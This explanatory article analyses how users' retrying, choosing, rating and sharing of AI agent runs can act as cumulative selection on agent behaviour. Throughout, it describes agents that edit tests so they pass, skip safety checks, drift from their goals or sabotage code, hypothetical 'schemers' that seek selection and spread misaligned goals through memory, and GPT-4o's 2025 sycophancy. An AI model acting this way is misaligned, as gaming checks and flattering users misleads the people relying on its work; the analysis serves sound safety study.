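# How users select among AI agent runs by retrying, choosing, rating, keeping and sharing

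## What user selection is and when it can change agent behaviour

User selection is the sorting people do when they keep some of what AI agents produce and throw away the rest. Sometimes they also keep the settings that seemed to produce the work they kept. An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor, a shell (a program that takes typed commands) or a browser. People do this sorting as a by-product of getting work done, and they don't need an opinion about how agents in general should behave to do it.

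Suppose a developer saves the state of her project, gives an agent a tedious restructuring task and leaves it alone for half an hour. The result breaks something, so she restores the saved state and starts again. The second attempt is no better, so she discards it too. The third passes the tests, and she keeps it. A data science team at Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, recommends roughly this routine and compares it to playing a slot machine. Another Anthropic team reports that Claude Code succeeds on the first attempt about a third of the time. If every attempt had that chance independently of the others, a developer would need about three attempts on average, as in this example.

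The developer has chosen among three attempts based on their results. Whether her choice changes the behaviour of the agent she uses tomorrow depends on what she keeps besides the code.

### Runs, configurations and dispositions

A run, or trajectory, is everything an agent does in one attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the final result. The configuration is what surrounds the model and persists between runs: instruction files, saved prompts, skills (packaged instructions for one kind of task), tool settings and the choice of model. The developer went through three runs, and her configuration stayed the same throughout.

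A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across tasks, such as writing a test before writing the code, or reporting success without checking. A goal is a disposition to bring about a particular result. This definition deliberately leaves open what goes on inside the model. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents that manage a simulated stock portfolio, takes the same approach. It uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the view that it is reasonable to treat a complex system as having goals wherever that helps to predict its behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes AI systems, similarly defines motivations as part of a model of what the system does with its inputs, so even a tendency to close every bracket it opens would count as one.

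Users mostly see a run's surface outcome rather than the agent's dispositions. The surface outcome is whatever is visible without close inspection, such as passing tests, a working screen or a confident summary. It matches the agent's dispositions only loosely. If one agent repairs a fault and another edits the test that detects the fault, the user sees a passing test in both cases.

### Goal drift, and why a filter might matter

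In goal drift, an agent's behaviour gradually departs from its assigned goal over a long run or a series of runs. Arike and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that is allowed to modify certain files. It respects this limit at first but later enters forbidden directories.

Their trading simulation makes drift measurable, because every stock serves either the assigned goal (say, profit) or a competing one (low emissions). Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, use the same simulation and score drift at each step as

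drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned money − misaligned money) / total money

The score is 0 when all the money is in stocks that serve the assigned goal and 1 when none of it is. An agent with 80 percent of the money in those stocks scores 0.2, and it can get back to 0 by moving the other 20 percent into them.

Goal drift need not be random, although biologists use "drift" for change by pure chance. In the trading simulation, Arike and colleagues fed the agents news and emails that favoured the competing goal. The agents drifted away from profit under pressure for low emissions, and away from low emissions under pressure for profit. But some departures do arise by chance, as when one run skips a check and another adds files that nobody asked for. Over many runs, such departures have no common direction.

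User selection can make small, accidental departures in agent behaviour add up. This can happen if users keep runs that depart in one particular way a little more often than other runs, and if something from the kept runs carries over into later ones.

Some researchers fear that selection could favour strategic behaviour, meaning good conduct that serves as a means to something else. *The behavioral selection model* uses the term "schemer" for a system that wants some consequence of being selected, and therefore seeks selection as a means to it. Such a system would try to produce whatever its users keep, so filtering results would not remove it. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, the process might start when an ambitious goal arises by chance in one running copy of a model, perhaps only once, and spreads to other copies through persistent memory or shared context.

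People disagree about how likely this is. Redwood Research's companion piece, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, rates spread during use as the most plausible route to consistently adversarial behaviour in current systems, but still as quite unlikely, because those systems are poor at stealth and long-term planning. A commenter under *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* is less worried, and expects selection among text memories to be weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning, the training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The commenter argues that if training has not already produced power-seeking values, everyday use is very unlikely to. These are all arguments from plausibility, and they depend partly on whether user selection has the structure that lets small differences accumulate.

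### Three conditions for cumulative selection

Evolutionary biology has a standard description of that structure. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ, different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory.

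Lewontin left the mechanism of inheritance open on purpose. A population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents through genes or through culture. Individuals also do not have to compete for anything scarce. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster. Because the principles are this general, it is reasonable to apply them to instruction files and memories.

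For agents, the conditions are variation in behaviour, different keep rates, and inheritance. The keep rate is the probability that a user keeps a run or configuration of a given kind. Inheritance means that a trait passes from a kept run to later runs through something that persists.

Some invented numbers show how much hangs on inheritance. Say that 10 percent of the configurations in circulation lead the agent to skip a slow safety check. Users keep these configurations 60 percent of the time and all others 50 percent of the time, because the work comes back sooner. If p is the share that skips the check, and k₁ and k₂ are the two keep rates, the share among the kept configurations is

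p′ = p·k₁ / (p·k₁ + (1 − p)·k₂)

which comes to 11.8 percent after one round. If the next round starts from faithful copies of the kept configurations, the odds grow by a factor of 1.2 every time, and after twenty rounds the share is 81 percent. If nothing carries over, each round starts again at 10 percent and ends at 11.8, and the thousandth round looks like the first. Real copying is less faithful and real keep rates change, so the speed means little. The contrast between the two cases does not depend on it.

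Agent runs vary easily because language models generate text partly at random, and a small difference early in a long run can change the rest of it. But runs can differ without any difference in disposition. The developer's three runs came from one model with one configuration. If that combination edits the test instead of fixing the fault in 30 percent of runs, it will still do so at the same rate after she keeps her favourite. Dispositions vary when the model, the instructions or the memories vary.

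User selection requires that differences in behaviour cause the differences in keep rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* compares nature's part in the process to a breeder's choice of animals. It also points out that unequal reproduction may be caused by the variation or by chance, so unequal reproduction alone does not establish selection. If the developer's third run passed only because a broken test server had started working again, her choice did not favour any behaviour of the agent.

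The opening case lacks inheritance, because keeping only a finished file changes nothing in the agent. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same, and a new session does not include the working text of the earlier run. Lewontin gives a parallel from theories of the origin of life, in which the earliest organic molecules did not copy themselves and so could not undergo natural selection.

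Behaviour can pass from one run to another only if something carries it. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals*, an essay on testing for this, lists memory files, shared code repositories, public communication channels and compactions, which are the summaries that replace an agent's context when it grows too long. Instruction files can also carry behaviour, as can the developer's finished file once a later run reads it. Menon and colleagues showed that the record of a run can carry behaviour without any change to weights. Most of the models they tested hardly drifted when they ran the whole simulation themselves, but several of them continued the drift when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted.

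Meeting each condition separately is still not enough for selection to change behaviour. The encyclopedia cites the philosopher Samir Okasha's point that the individuals that reproduce most must also be the ones whose offspring resemble them. A user might discard bad runs and maintain a detailed instruction file, but write the file from a style guide unrelated to the runs she kept. Her agents would inherit a lot from the file, but her choice of runs would not affect what they inherit. A population can also satisfy Lewontin's principles without changing, because selection keeps a mixture of types in balance. We can use the conditions to identify where change could accumulate, but we have to measure its size and direction.

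*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model of selection among AI agents. It defines a lineage as a population of copies of an agent, which may be successive versions of a configuration. Only copies that take the rewarded action produce further copies, and these inherit the way their lineage divides itself between finishing the task and observing a rule of conduct. One of the paper's real-life examples is a customer who gives the next job to the instance that completed the last one. However, two fresh instances of the same model with the same configuration are interchangeable, so the customer's choice has an effect only if the favoured instance has a memory or conversation history that the other lacks.

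### Filtering, selection and correction

The encyclopedia separates a "focused" use of "natural selection", which covers a single sorting step, from a "capacious" use, which covers a whole cycle that includes inheritance and can repeat. "User selection" is ambiguous in the same way. Selection in general means keeping some variants more often than others because of how they differ. Filtering is selection that stops after one step. The user gets a better result, but the next run starts from the same point as the last one. Cumulative selection requires the survivors of one round to supply the material for the next.

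Correcting an agent is different from selecting among its runs. The reinforcement learning engineers at Anthropic noticed that Claude Code kept making the same mistaken tool calls, so they added lines to its instruction file telling it to use the testing program pytest and to stop changing directories unnecessarily. Every later run inherits the change by reading those lines. But the engineers wrote a fix for a fault they had identified, without comparing variants and keeping the best one.

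The difference matters because selection preserves whatever the kept variant happened to contain, including habits that nobody examined. A correction aims at a fault that somebody has seen, although it may have side effects. In practice, the two overlap. For example, Anthropic's data infrastructure team asks Claude Code at the end of a session to suggest improvements to its own instruction file. A user who rewrites the suggestions is correcting, while one who keeps whichever ones seem to coincide with good sessions is selecting among texts that the agent wrote.

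Biologists and philosophers have argued about how worrying human-run selection is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, calls the breeder case domestication and contrasts it with blind selection. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues answer that breeding can go wrong too, because people will have to judge complex systems by their outward traits, which is a poor way to detect rare catastrophic failures. User selection is closer to breeding, because users control what gets copied. But it doesn't fit exactly, because each user is trying to finish a task and no one has decided what the agents should become.

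### Five practices and their carriers

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes that regulators look beyond the model and ask whether the system around it can become a lineage. Users' everyday practices also differ in whether they allow this to happen.

| Practice | What the user compares | What persists | Who inherits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying a failed run | The latest result with the user's idea of an acceptable one | The accepted result | Nobody, unless later runs read that result |
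| Choosing among several runs | Results of the same task, side by side | The chosen result | Nobody, unless later runs read that result |
| Rating | An answer with what the user hoped for, or with another answer | A record held by the provider | Users of a later model, if the provider trains on the record |
| Keeping a configuration | Work done with one set of instructions, memories, skills or settings and work done with another | The configuration itself | Later runs by the same user or on the same project |
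| Sharing | Another person's setup and reported success with one's own | A copy of the configuration, or an imitation of it | Other users' runs |

A user who copies a shared agent setup may get behaviour that neither she nor the person who shared it has looked at. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who imitate more successful peers. These users can tell each other which AI model and general attitude they chose and how satisfied they are, but not what strategy their assistants follow, because they typically do not know it.

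One practice can also lead to another. After keeping her third run because the tests passed, the developer might ask the agent to write down what worked, save the note in the project's instruction file, and show the file to a colleague. Her choice could then affect how the colleague's agent behaves. Anthropic's data infrastructure team shares workflows in a similar way, by holding sessions where members demonstrate them.

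## Retrying failed runs and choosing among several attempts

A developer who is unhappy with her agent's first result can rerun the task until a result looks acceptable, or start several runs at once and take the one she likes best. Either way, she chooses based on what she can see of the finished runs. Her choice affects which code and errors enter her project, but it doesn't change the agent unless she also keeps something that later runs read.

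### Accepting a run or starting again

In 2025, a data science team at Anthropic recommended a "slot machine" routine (save, run, inspect, then accept or reset). The team uses it for merge conflicts (clashes between two sets of edits to the same file) and for restructuring that is too complicated for an editor's macros but too small to be a major project. It advises starting over instead of correcting the agent's mistakes, because starting over often works better.

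Resetting is pure filtering, because the next attempt is a fresh draw from the same range of possible runs. If the user instead corrects the agent within the same session, the failed attempt stays in the agent's context and can influence what comes next.

Some teams at Anthropic work through problems with the agent instead of starting again. The reinforcement learning engineers first give it one quick prompt, which fails about two times in three, and then guide it step by step. The API team recommends iterating with the agent from the start. The Claude Code team has the agent run builds, tests and style checks on its own work and continue until they pass. Much of the retrying then happens within a single run, and the user sees only the version that passed.

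### How many accepted runs are bad

Inspection is imperfect, so some of the runs that users accept are bad. Let p be the chance that a run is good, s the chance that the user accepts a good run, and f the chance that she accepts a bad one. On any attempt she accepts a good run with probability ps and a bad run with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise she resets and tries again. If every attempt has the same chances, the rejected attempts tell us nothing about the one she finally accepts, and the share of accepted runs that are bad is

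(1 − p)f / (ps + (1 − p)f)

This is the earlier formula for one round of selection, with f and s as the two keep rates. For example, a fairly careful user might accept 95 percent of good runs and 20 percent of bad ones. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

| Chance that a run is good | Average number of attempts | Share of accepted runs that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 2% |
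| 50% | 1.7 | 17% |
| 33% | 2.2 | 30% |
| 10% | 3.6 | 65% |

The user is equally careful in every row. Her results get worse because a hard task produces many more bad runs for each good one, and she might accept any of them by mistake. The odds that an accepted run is bad are (1 − p)/p times f/s, so going from p = 0.5 to p = 0.1 multiplies them by nine. To bring the share of accepted runs that are bad back to 17 percent on the hard task, she would have to cut f from 20 percent to about 2 percent.

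Inspection still helps on the hard task, since without it 90 percent of the runs she used would be bad. But because her inspection is imperfect, retrying until a run passes makes accepted errors more common. If she allowed the agent one attempt and did the work herself whenever she rejected it, 18 percent of her hard tasks would end in an accepted error. This rises to about 41 percent with up to three attempts and 65 percent with no limit. Correct results from the agent also become more common, rising from 9.5 percent of tasks with one attempt to 35 percent with no limit, so whether to continue depends on how much harm an undetected error would do compared with the effort of doing the work by hand.

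Anthropic's first-attempt success rate of about a third may overstate p, because engineers report the runs that seemed to work. The reported rate is therefore closer to the acceptance rate, ps + (1 − p)f. If the acceptance rate were one third, with the same invented s and f, p would be only 0.18 and about half of the accepted runs would be bad. This is probably too pessimistic, because engineers who go on using the code will find some of those faults later. But a success rate based on users' judgments still includes their mistakes.

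Users rarely know p in advance, but the number of failed attempts is evidence about it. Suppose half of a user's tasks have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.1, and she can't tell which is which. Among the runs she accepts at the first attempt, 33 percent are bad. Among those she accepts at the fifth attempt, 56 percent are bad, because she has already accepted results for most of the easy tasks. So a result that passes after several failures deserves more suspicion than one that passes at once, although the user may be tired by then and inclined to be less suspicious.

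Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, derive the same relationship while studying how to train models on their own solutions to mathematics problems, where an automatic verifier decides which solutions to use. Their formula is the one above with s = 1, and they prove that for problems where a solution first passes after N attempts, the expected share of false positives (bad solutions that pass) rises with N. They also asked human experts to recheck samples of solutions that had passed. False positives made up 28 percent of these solutions where two attempts were enough to produce both a pass and a fail, 35 percent where it took three or four, and 49 percent where it took five to eight.

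Rao and colleagues also had two language models do the rechecking, and the models found far fewer errors than the experts did. For the hardest group, one model's estimate of the share of false positives was 24 percent and the other's was 13 percent. Both models' estimates showed the same upward trend as the experts', but a developer who relied on a similar model to review her agent's work would underestimate the share of false positives by half or more. Because the experiment used mathematics problems and an automatic verifier, it supports the upward trend but provides little evidence of how high the share would be when people inspect agent runs.

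Software tests can also accept faulty attempts. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write short programs, accepted those that passed a standard set of tests, and then checked the accepted programs against a much larger hidden set. Weaker models had a larger share of accepted programs that failed the hidden tests. For some of these models, the share was so high that even unlimited retries could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model. Most of the gap came from a subset of tasks whose standard tests were poor.

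In the same experiment, Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty of between 0 and 8 for each false positive, and looked for the best maximum number of attempts. Even with free computing, the best maximum was often below ten once false positives carried a penalty. With a weak model and a large penalty, it could be zero, meaning that the user would do better not to ask the model at all. The models tested are old, and newer ones have a higher p on tasks of this kind, but people also give newer models harder tasks, which lowers p again.

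The value of f depends heavily on the kind of fault. It is near zero for a program that crashes at once, but can be very high for a subtle flaw in a working program. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 100 developers working with coding agents in which 94 percent failed to notice sabotage by the agent. When a monitoring system gave explicit warnings, 56 percent still accepted the malicious code. If f is 0.94 and s is 0.95, inspection hardly filters at all.

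Retrying also changes the mix of errors. Suppose four in five bad runs fail visibly and the user always rejects them, while the rest look fine and she always accepts them. Her overall f is 0.2, as in the table, but every bad run she keeps looks fine. Retrying removes the obvious failures and leaves the hidden ones, whether or not the agent tends to hide its failures.

### Choosing among parallel runs

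Some products now generate the alternatives at the same time. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can make several attempts at one task on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* calls these "best-of-N runs" and gives a maximum of four. The default is one, according to OpenAI's *Command line options*, so users get several attempts only if they request them. *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the announcement, which presented the feature as a quick way to explore solutions and "pick the best approach".

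Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, has a similar command that sends one task to several models. According to Cursor's documentation page *Worktrees*, each model works in its own worktree, a separate working copy of the project, so the models can't interfere with each other or with the user's main copy. Cursor merges nothing automatically. The user chooses one result and brings its changes into the main copy. The other copies stay on the machine until she deletes them or an automatic clean-up removes them (the default limit is 25 worktrees).

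A user compares different things depending on the task. For work on a web page, she can look at the page itself. The conference organiser AI Engineer describes users of Cursor's feature previewing the different interfaces before choosing one. For work on a program's internals, she may have only the code, the test results and each agent's account of what it did.

The two products offer different kinds of choice. If one model with one configuration makes four attempts, the attempts differ by chance, and the user is choosing a run. If three models make one attempt each, the user is also choosing a model, which is part of the configuration. If she then sets the winning model as her default, every later run will reflect that model's tendencies, so choosing among parallel attempts can have a lasting effect without any memory or instruction file.

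A single comparison is weak evidence about which model is better. Suppose model A produces a good result 60 percent of the time and model B 50 percent. Suppose also that the user always recognises a good result and tosses a coin when both runs are good or both are bad. She will pick A's run only 55 percent of the time, so if she chooses her default model from one comparison, she will adopt the worse model 45 percent of the time. Many comparisons on varied tasks would give a much clearer answer.

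Some users have questioned the value of choosing among several attempts. In the Cursor forum thread *What's the point of multiple agents?*, one reply says that different models have different strengths and that comparing them side by side is faster than trying them in turn. Another user answers that they don't see the value either. Cursor could also run one prompt several times on the same model, which a user in the thread *Cursor 2.0.x* calls redundant because the results would presumably be very similar. This objection is reasonable because the gain from choosing depends on how much the runs differ.

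### What the best of several runs gains

The size of the gain is easiest to see if quality follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. With n independent runs, measured in standard deviations from the average, the expected quality of the best one is

eₙ = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the density of the normal curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that a run falls below x. The factor n appears because any of the n runs may be the best. The other n − 1 must all fall below it. The result is 0.56 for two runs, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen, so each doubling adds less than the last while requiring twice as many additional runs.

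A user who could see true quality would gain the full eₙ standard deviations. In practice she picks the run with the highest apparent quality. Let ρ be the correlation between apparent and true quality. If the two are jointly normal, a run that looks one standard deviation better than average is, on average, ρ standard deviations better in truth. The chosen run looks eₙ standard deviations better than average, so its expected true gain is

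ρ · eₙ

standard deviations. Suppose runs on some task average 60 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10. Perfect choice among four would give 70.3 points on average. With a correlation of 0.5 the user gets 65.1, and doubling the number of runs to eight brings her only to 67.1. She would gain more by inspecting four runs better.

The same derivation applies to any trait that correlates with apparent quality. If the correlation is r, the trait shifts by r · eₙ of its own standard deviations, whether or not the user cares about it or even notices it. Suppose the agent's closing summaries average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, and longer summaries make the work look slightly better, with a correlation of 0.4. The runs that win a four-way choice will then have summaries averaging about 221 words.

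The same can happen to a trait that matters more. Suppose 10 percent of runs skip a slow safety check because their tendency to cut corners passes some threshold, and this tendency has a correlation of 0.2 with apparent quality. If the two are again jointly normal, choosing the best-looking of four runs raises the share of chosen runs that skip the check to about 14 percent. If the correlation were negative, the share would fall, so best-of-n can also make bad habits less common when they make the work look worse.

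Without inheritance, the next four runs start from 10 percent again. But the project now contains the output of the kept runs, which later agents may read as examples.

The linear rule is least reliable at the extremes. If a few runs look excellent because they passed the tests without doing the work, choosing among very many candidates will tend to select those runs, and true quality can fall as the number of candidates grows. This is less likely with four or eight candidates, but it can still happen.

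### Yardsticks for an imperfect chooser

An experiment with a model as the judge gives some idea of how much an imperfect chooser can gain. Panchal (2026), in *FunDM*, used 799 recorded agent runs on 100 programming tasks, with eight runs for every task except one, which had seven. All the runs came from the same coding model and agent framework, and hidden tests determined which had succeeded. Panchal included only tasks with at least one passing and one failing run, so a perfect chooser would solve all 100. Choosing at random would solve 54.9 on average.

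The judge was a small open model, Qwen3-8B, which read the task and the recent text of each run and estimated the chance that the final changes would pass. Taking the run with the highest estimate solved 74 tasks, which closed about 42 percent of the gap between random and perfect choice. Within a task, the judge rated a passing run above a failing one 76 percent of the time. Another selector that Panchal tested solved only 44 tasks, so judging runs by the wrong criteria can give worse results than choosing at random.

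Panchal also trained small add-on networks to imitate the judge. The runs they picked solved about 74.5 of the 100 tasks on average, but they picked a different run from the judge on 60 to 69 tasks. Several runs of a task often pass, so two choosers can find working code equally often and still keep different runs. A chooser's success rate therefore does not determine which other traits it favours.

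The figures probably overstate the benefit of best-of-n somewhat. In everyday use, the runs in many sets will all succeed or all fail, and choosing among them cannot change the number of working results. Unlike the judge, a human developer knows what she wanted and can try the program, but she may not read eight long records with equal care.

There seems to be no published study of how users choose among rival agent runs of the same task, or how well they choose, although websites where visitors vote between two agents' results may hold relevant data. The closest evidence is about running agents in parallel in general, and it suggests that most developers use parallel sessions for other purposes.

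Long and colleagues interviewed 14 researchers and developers in a Microsoft research organisation, all of whom regularly ran several coding agents at once. The participants estimated that they did about 45 percent of their coding this way, typically with three sessions. They mostly gave the sessions different tasks, to use time they would otherwise spend waiting. Eleven of the 14 divided the code or the tasks so that agents would not touch each other's work. One said that reconciling overlapping work in the same repository (a project's store of code and its history) took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

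Interview participants also missed agents' questions, forgot what they had asked for, and found long logs overwhelming. Some asked for short summaries, and one reported reading many of the agents' notes without looking at the code. How good a run seems to such a user depends largely on how well the agent describes it. Long and colleagues then built a dashboard for supervising parallel agents and tested it with 16 developers, who completed tasks 63 percent faster but did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. Completing more runs with no more control over each would, if anything, leave developers less attention for each decision to accept or reject one.

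### What developers keep in practice

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public record of such decisions. It gathers almost 18,000 real coding sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. The developers had installed a tool from the company Entire.io that logs agent sessions, links them to commits (the saved changes that make up a project's history), and works out which lines in each commit came from the agent and which from the human. The second version of the dataset, from September 2026, contains more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls.

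The participants volunteered and were willing to publish their sessions, so they are early adopters rather than typical users. About 16 percent of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. About 69 percent involve Claude Code, and the figures on how users intervene come only from those sessions.

After about 46 percent of prompts, users pushed back in their next message by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. A language model labelled the messages, and Baumann and colleagues checked its labels against human ones. Users also interrupted the agent while it was working in 4.5 percent of turns. Interruptions were particularly common when the agent had just finished a plan and was about to carry it out, so that users were judging the plan rather than its results.

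These numbers suggest that developers often steer a run instead of accepting or discarding it whole. Pushback is mostly what the previous section called correction, since the user is responding to a fault she has seen. But the categories overlap, because a rejection can amount to a retry within the same session.

Baumann and colleagues report two figures for how much agent code users keep. Of all the lines that agents wrote, including those the agents later replaced themselves, 59.4 percent ended up in a commit. Of the lines that remained after agents had finished rewriting their own work, users kept 65.4 percent. The second figure is closer to a keep rate because it leaves out changes that the agents made, but it is still an imperfect measure of user choice, since agents typically rewrote their work after the user had objected to it.

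Humans deleted 29.8 percent of all the code the agents wrote, which accounts for most of the missing code. Some of it might have survived in another form, for example if a developer moved a function to a different file. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand and found nothing similar in the commit for 92 of them, so the deletions mostly reflect real rejection.

A keep rate alone does not measure how well users choose, because it depends on both the quality of the work and how carefully users inspect it. In the notation used earlier, it corresponds to ps + (1 − p)f. If users accepted or rejected whole runs, an acceptance rate of 57.5 percent would fit p = 0.5 and f = 0.2, with 17 percent of accepted runs bad. It would fit p = 0.3 and f = 0.41 equally well, with about half of accepted runs bad.

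This ambiguity affects one of the main comparisons in the dataset. Users kept 69.9 percent of the agent's net output in sessions where it wrote at least 99 percent of the committed code (often called vibe coding), and 62.6 percent in sessions where human and agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that the agents may have done better work in the vibe coding sessions or that the users may have looked less closely. Vibe coding also introduced more security faults per line, so less careful review is hard to rule out.

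The retention figures cover only the 47.7 percent of sessions that could be clearly matched to the committed lines they produced. A more serious gap is that the dataset omits sessions in which the user threw away everything the agent did, because the tool publishes a session's log only along with a commit. A developer who discarded two runs and kept the third would probably appear to have had one successful session. SWE-chat therefore shows which lines users keep from runs they have at least partly accepted, but it misses the resets that are central to the slot-machine routine.

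Nobody knows how many sessions are missing, but Baumann and colleagues show how much they could lower another measure, the average success score. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average of 73.2 out of 100. If 10 percent of all sessions were abandoned and missing from the data, and each deserved a zero, the average would be 65.9, and with 30 percent it would be 51.2. Similarly, if a fifth of all agent-written lines were in abandoned sessions missing from the data, the share of lines that reached a commit would drop from 59.4 percent to about 47.5 percent.

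Retention can also mean how long code lasts after a project merges it into its main code, and the choice of method matters even more for this measure. Previous studies had disagreed about whether agent code goes unmodified for longer than human code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 merged lines. They ran 88 versions of the analysis, varying nine measurement choices, such as whether to count lines or whole contributions and whether to compare code only within the same repository.

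When analyses found a difference between human code and code from agents that work under human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, the agents' code almost always lasted longer, though how much longer depended on the choice of analysis. For Devin, an agent that works autonomously, whether there was a difference at all depended on that choice. In comparisons across repositories, 15 of 22 analyses found that people modified Devin's code sooner than human code when each line counted as independent evidence. Only 3 did once the analysis accounted for lines in the same repository tending to change together, and randomly shuffled labels produced about as many. Comparisons within repositories showed no difference.

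A single commit can rewrite thousands of lines, so a huge number of lines may represent only a few human decisions. Rahman and colleagues also applied the designs of five published studies to their own data, and in each case changing one choice was enough to change the result. They measured survival after merging, whereas Baumann and colleagues measured what users kept when they committed, so neither study's numbers can be used to correct the other's. But SWE-chat's retention figures also count lines, so they might change if each session or repository had equal weight.

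## Rating answers with thumbs up and thumbs down

When a developer resets a failed run or picks one of four results, she affects only her own project, but a rating goes to the company that provides the model. If the company trains on these ratings, the preferences of the people who gave them influence how the next version behaves for everyone, including the great majority who never rate anything.

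Most evidence on ratings is about chat assistants. The problems described here are probably worse for agents, because people rating an agent's run have often seen only the result and the agent's summary, whereas they can usually read a whole chat answer before rating it.

### Who rates, and what a rating covers

Users rarely rate answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) covers nine weeks in which 372 developers at Google used the company's internal coding assistant fairly regularly. They had about 6,300 conversations and rated about 200 turns, which is 0.6 percent of all turns, or roughly one rating for every two developers.

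Users who do rate answers mostly approve of them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 563,612 rated interactions with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8 percent had a thumbs-up. The monthly share rose from 72.8 percent in December 2024 to 83.7 percent in October 2025.

A share of 80 percent doesn't mean that 80 percent of answers satisfied people, because satisfied and dissatisfied users may differ in how readily they click. Let q be the share of answers that satisfy, and let a₁ and a₂ be the chances that a satisfied and a dissatisfied user leaves a rating. If all of them rate honestly, then

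thumbs-up / thumbs-down = q/(1 − q) × a₁/a₂

The observed ratio is about 4. If both groups click equally often, q is 80 percent. It is 92 percent if dissatisfied users are three times as likely to click, and 57 percent if satisfied users are the ones three times as likely to click. For the same reason, the rise over the year might reflect better answers or a change in who rates them. ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of engineering case studies, reports that OpenAI's users typically rate only extremely good or extremely bad interactions, so problems in the many interactions in between go unreported.

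Other measures of satisfaction give different results. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to infer satisfaction from a representative sample of conversations. According to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones by mid-2025. The ratio was seven to one for conversations about self-expression and lowest for multimedia and technical help. Messages asking for information or advice scored consistently higher, both in the model's ratings and in direct user feedback, according to a passage by Chatterji and colleagues quoted in National Review.

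The inferred figures are not very reliable, though. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the study's methods, notes that human judges barely agreed on the quality of an interaction. Their kappa was 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Nam and colleagues at Google also inferred satisfaction from developers' next messages and found the opposite balance, with about 7 percent of turns negative and 1 percent positive. Developers who are happy with some code have little reason to say so, but unhappy ones have to ask for a change. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*, a 2025 study, used a language model to interview people about the chatbots they had used. Users were much more lenient in their explicit scores than in their interview answers, and the scores correlated only weakly with the sentiment of those answers.

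A thumbs up or thumbs down is attached to one message, but the user may be reacting to everything that led up to it. Sharma and colleagues treat each rating as applying to the entire conversation, and their data includes all the turns before the rated message. This ambiguity matters more for agents, because a run can contain dozens of steps. If a user likes the result of a run in which the agent skipped a safety check, a provider that rewards the whole run also rewards skipping the check.

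### From the click to the next model

A provider can use ratings only as statistics, for example to find out which kinds of question its model handles badly, but this changes the model only if someone acts on the findings. Ratings have a more direct effect when they influence whether a new version is released. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives a candidate model to a small number of users before release and compares it with the current model on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users in this test are selecting among whole models, though few of them know it.

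Ratings can also enter training itself. In the reinforcement learning that OpenAI describes, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. If one of the signals comes from thumbs data, all three conditions for cumulative selection are in place. Responses vary, users approve of some kinds more than others, and the weights pass the favoured tendencies on. (An agent that stored highly rated answers as memories could achieve something similar without training.)

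Many providers train a preference model, which predicts which of two responses people would prefer, and use its predictions rather than raw clicks as the reward. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now also train on synthetic data generated from written specifications of how the model should behave. How much users' ratings shape a model therefore depends on the weight the provider gives them, which providers rarely publish.

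### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of ratings apparently going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI said it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples users reported, including praise for an absurd business idea and support for a user's decision to stop taking medication.

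This OpenAI update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers and that this probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

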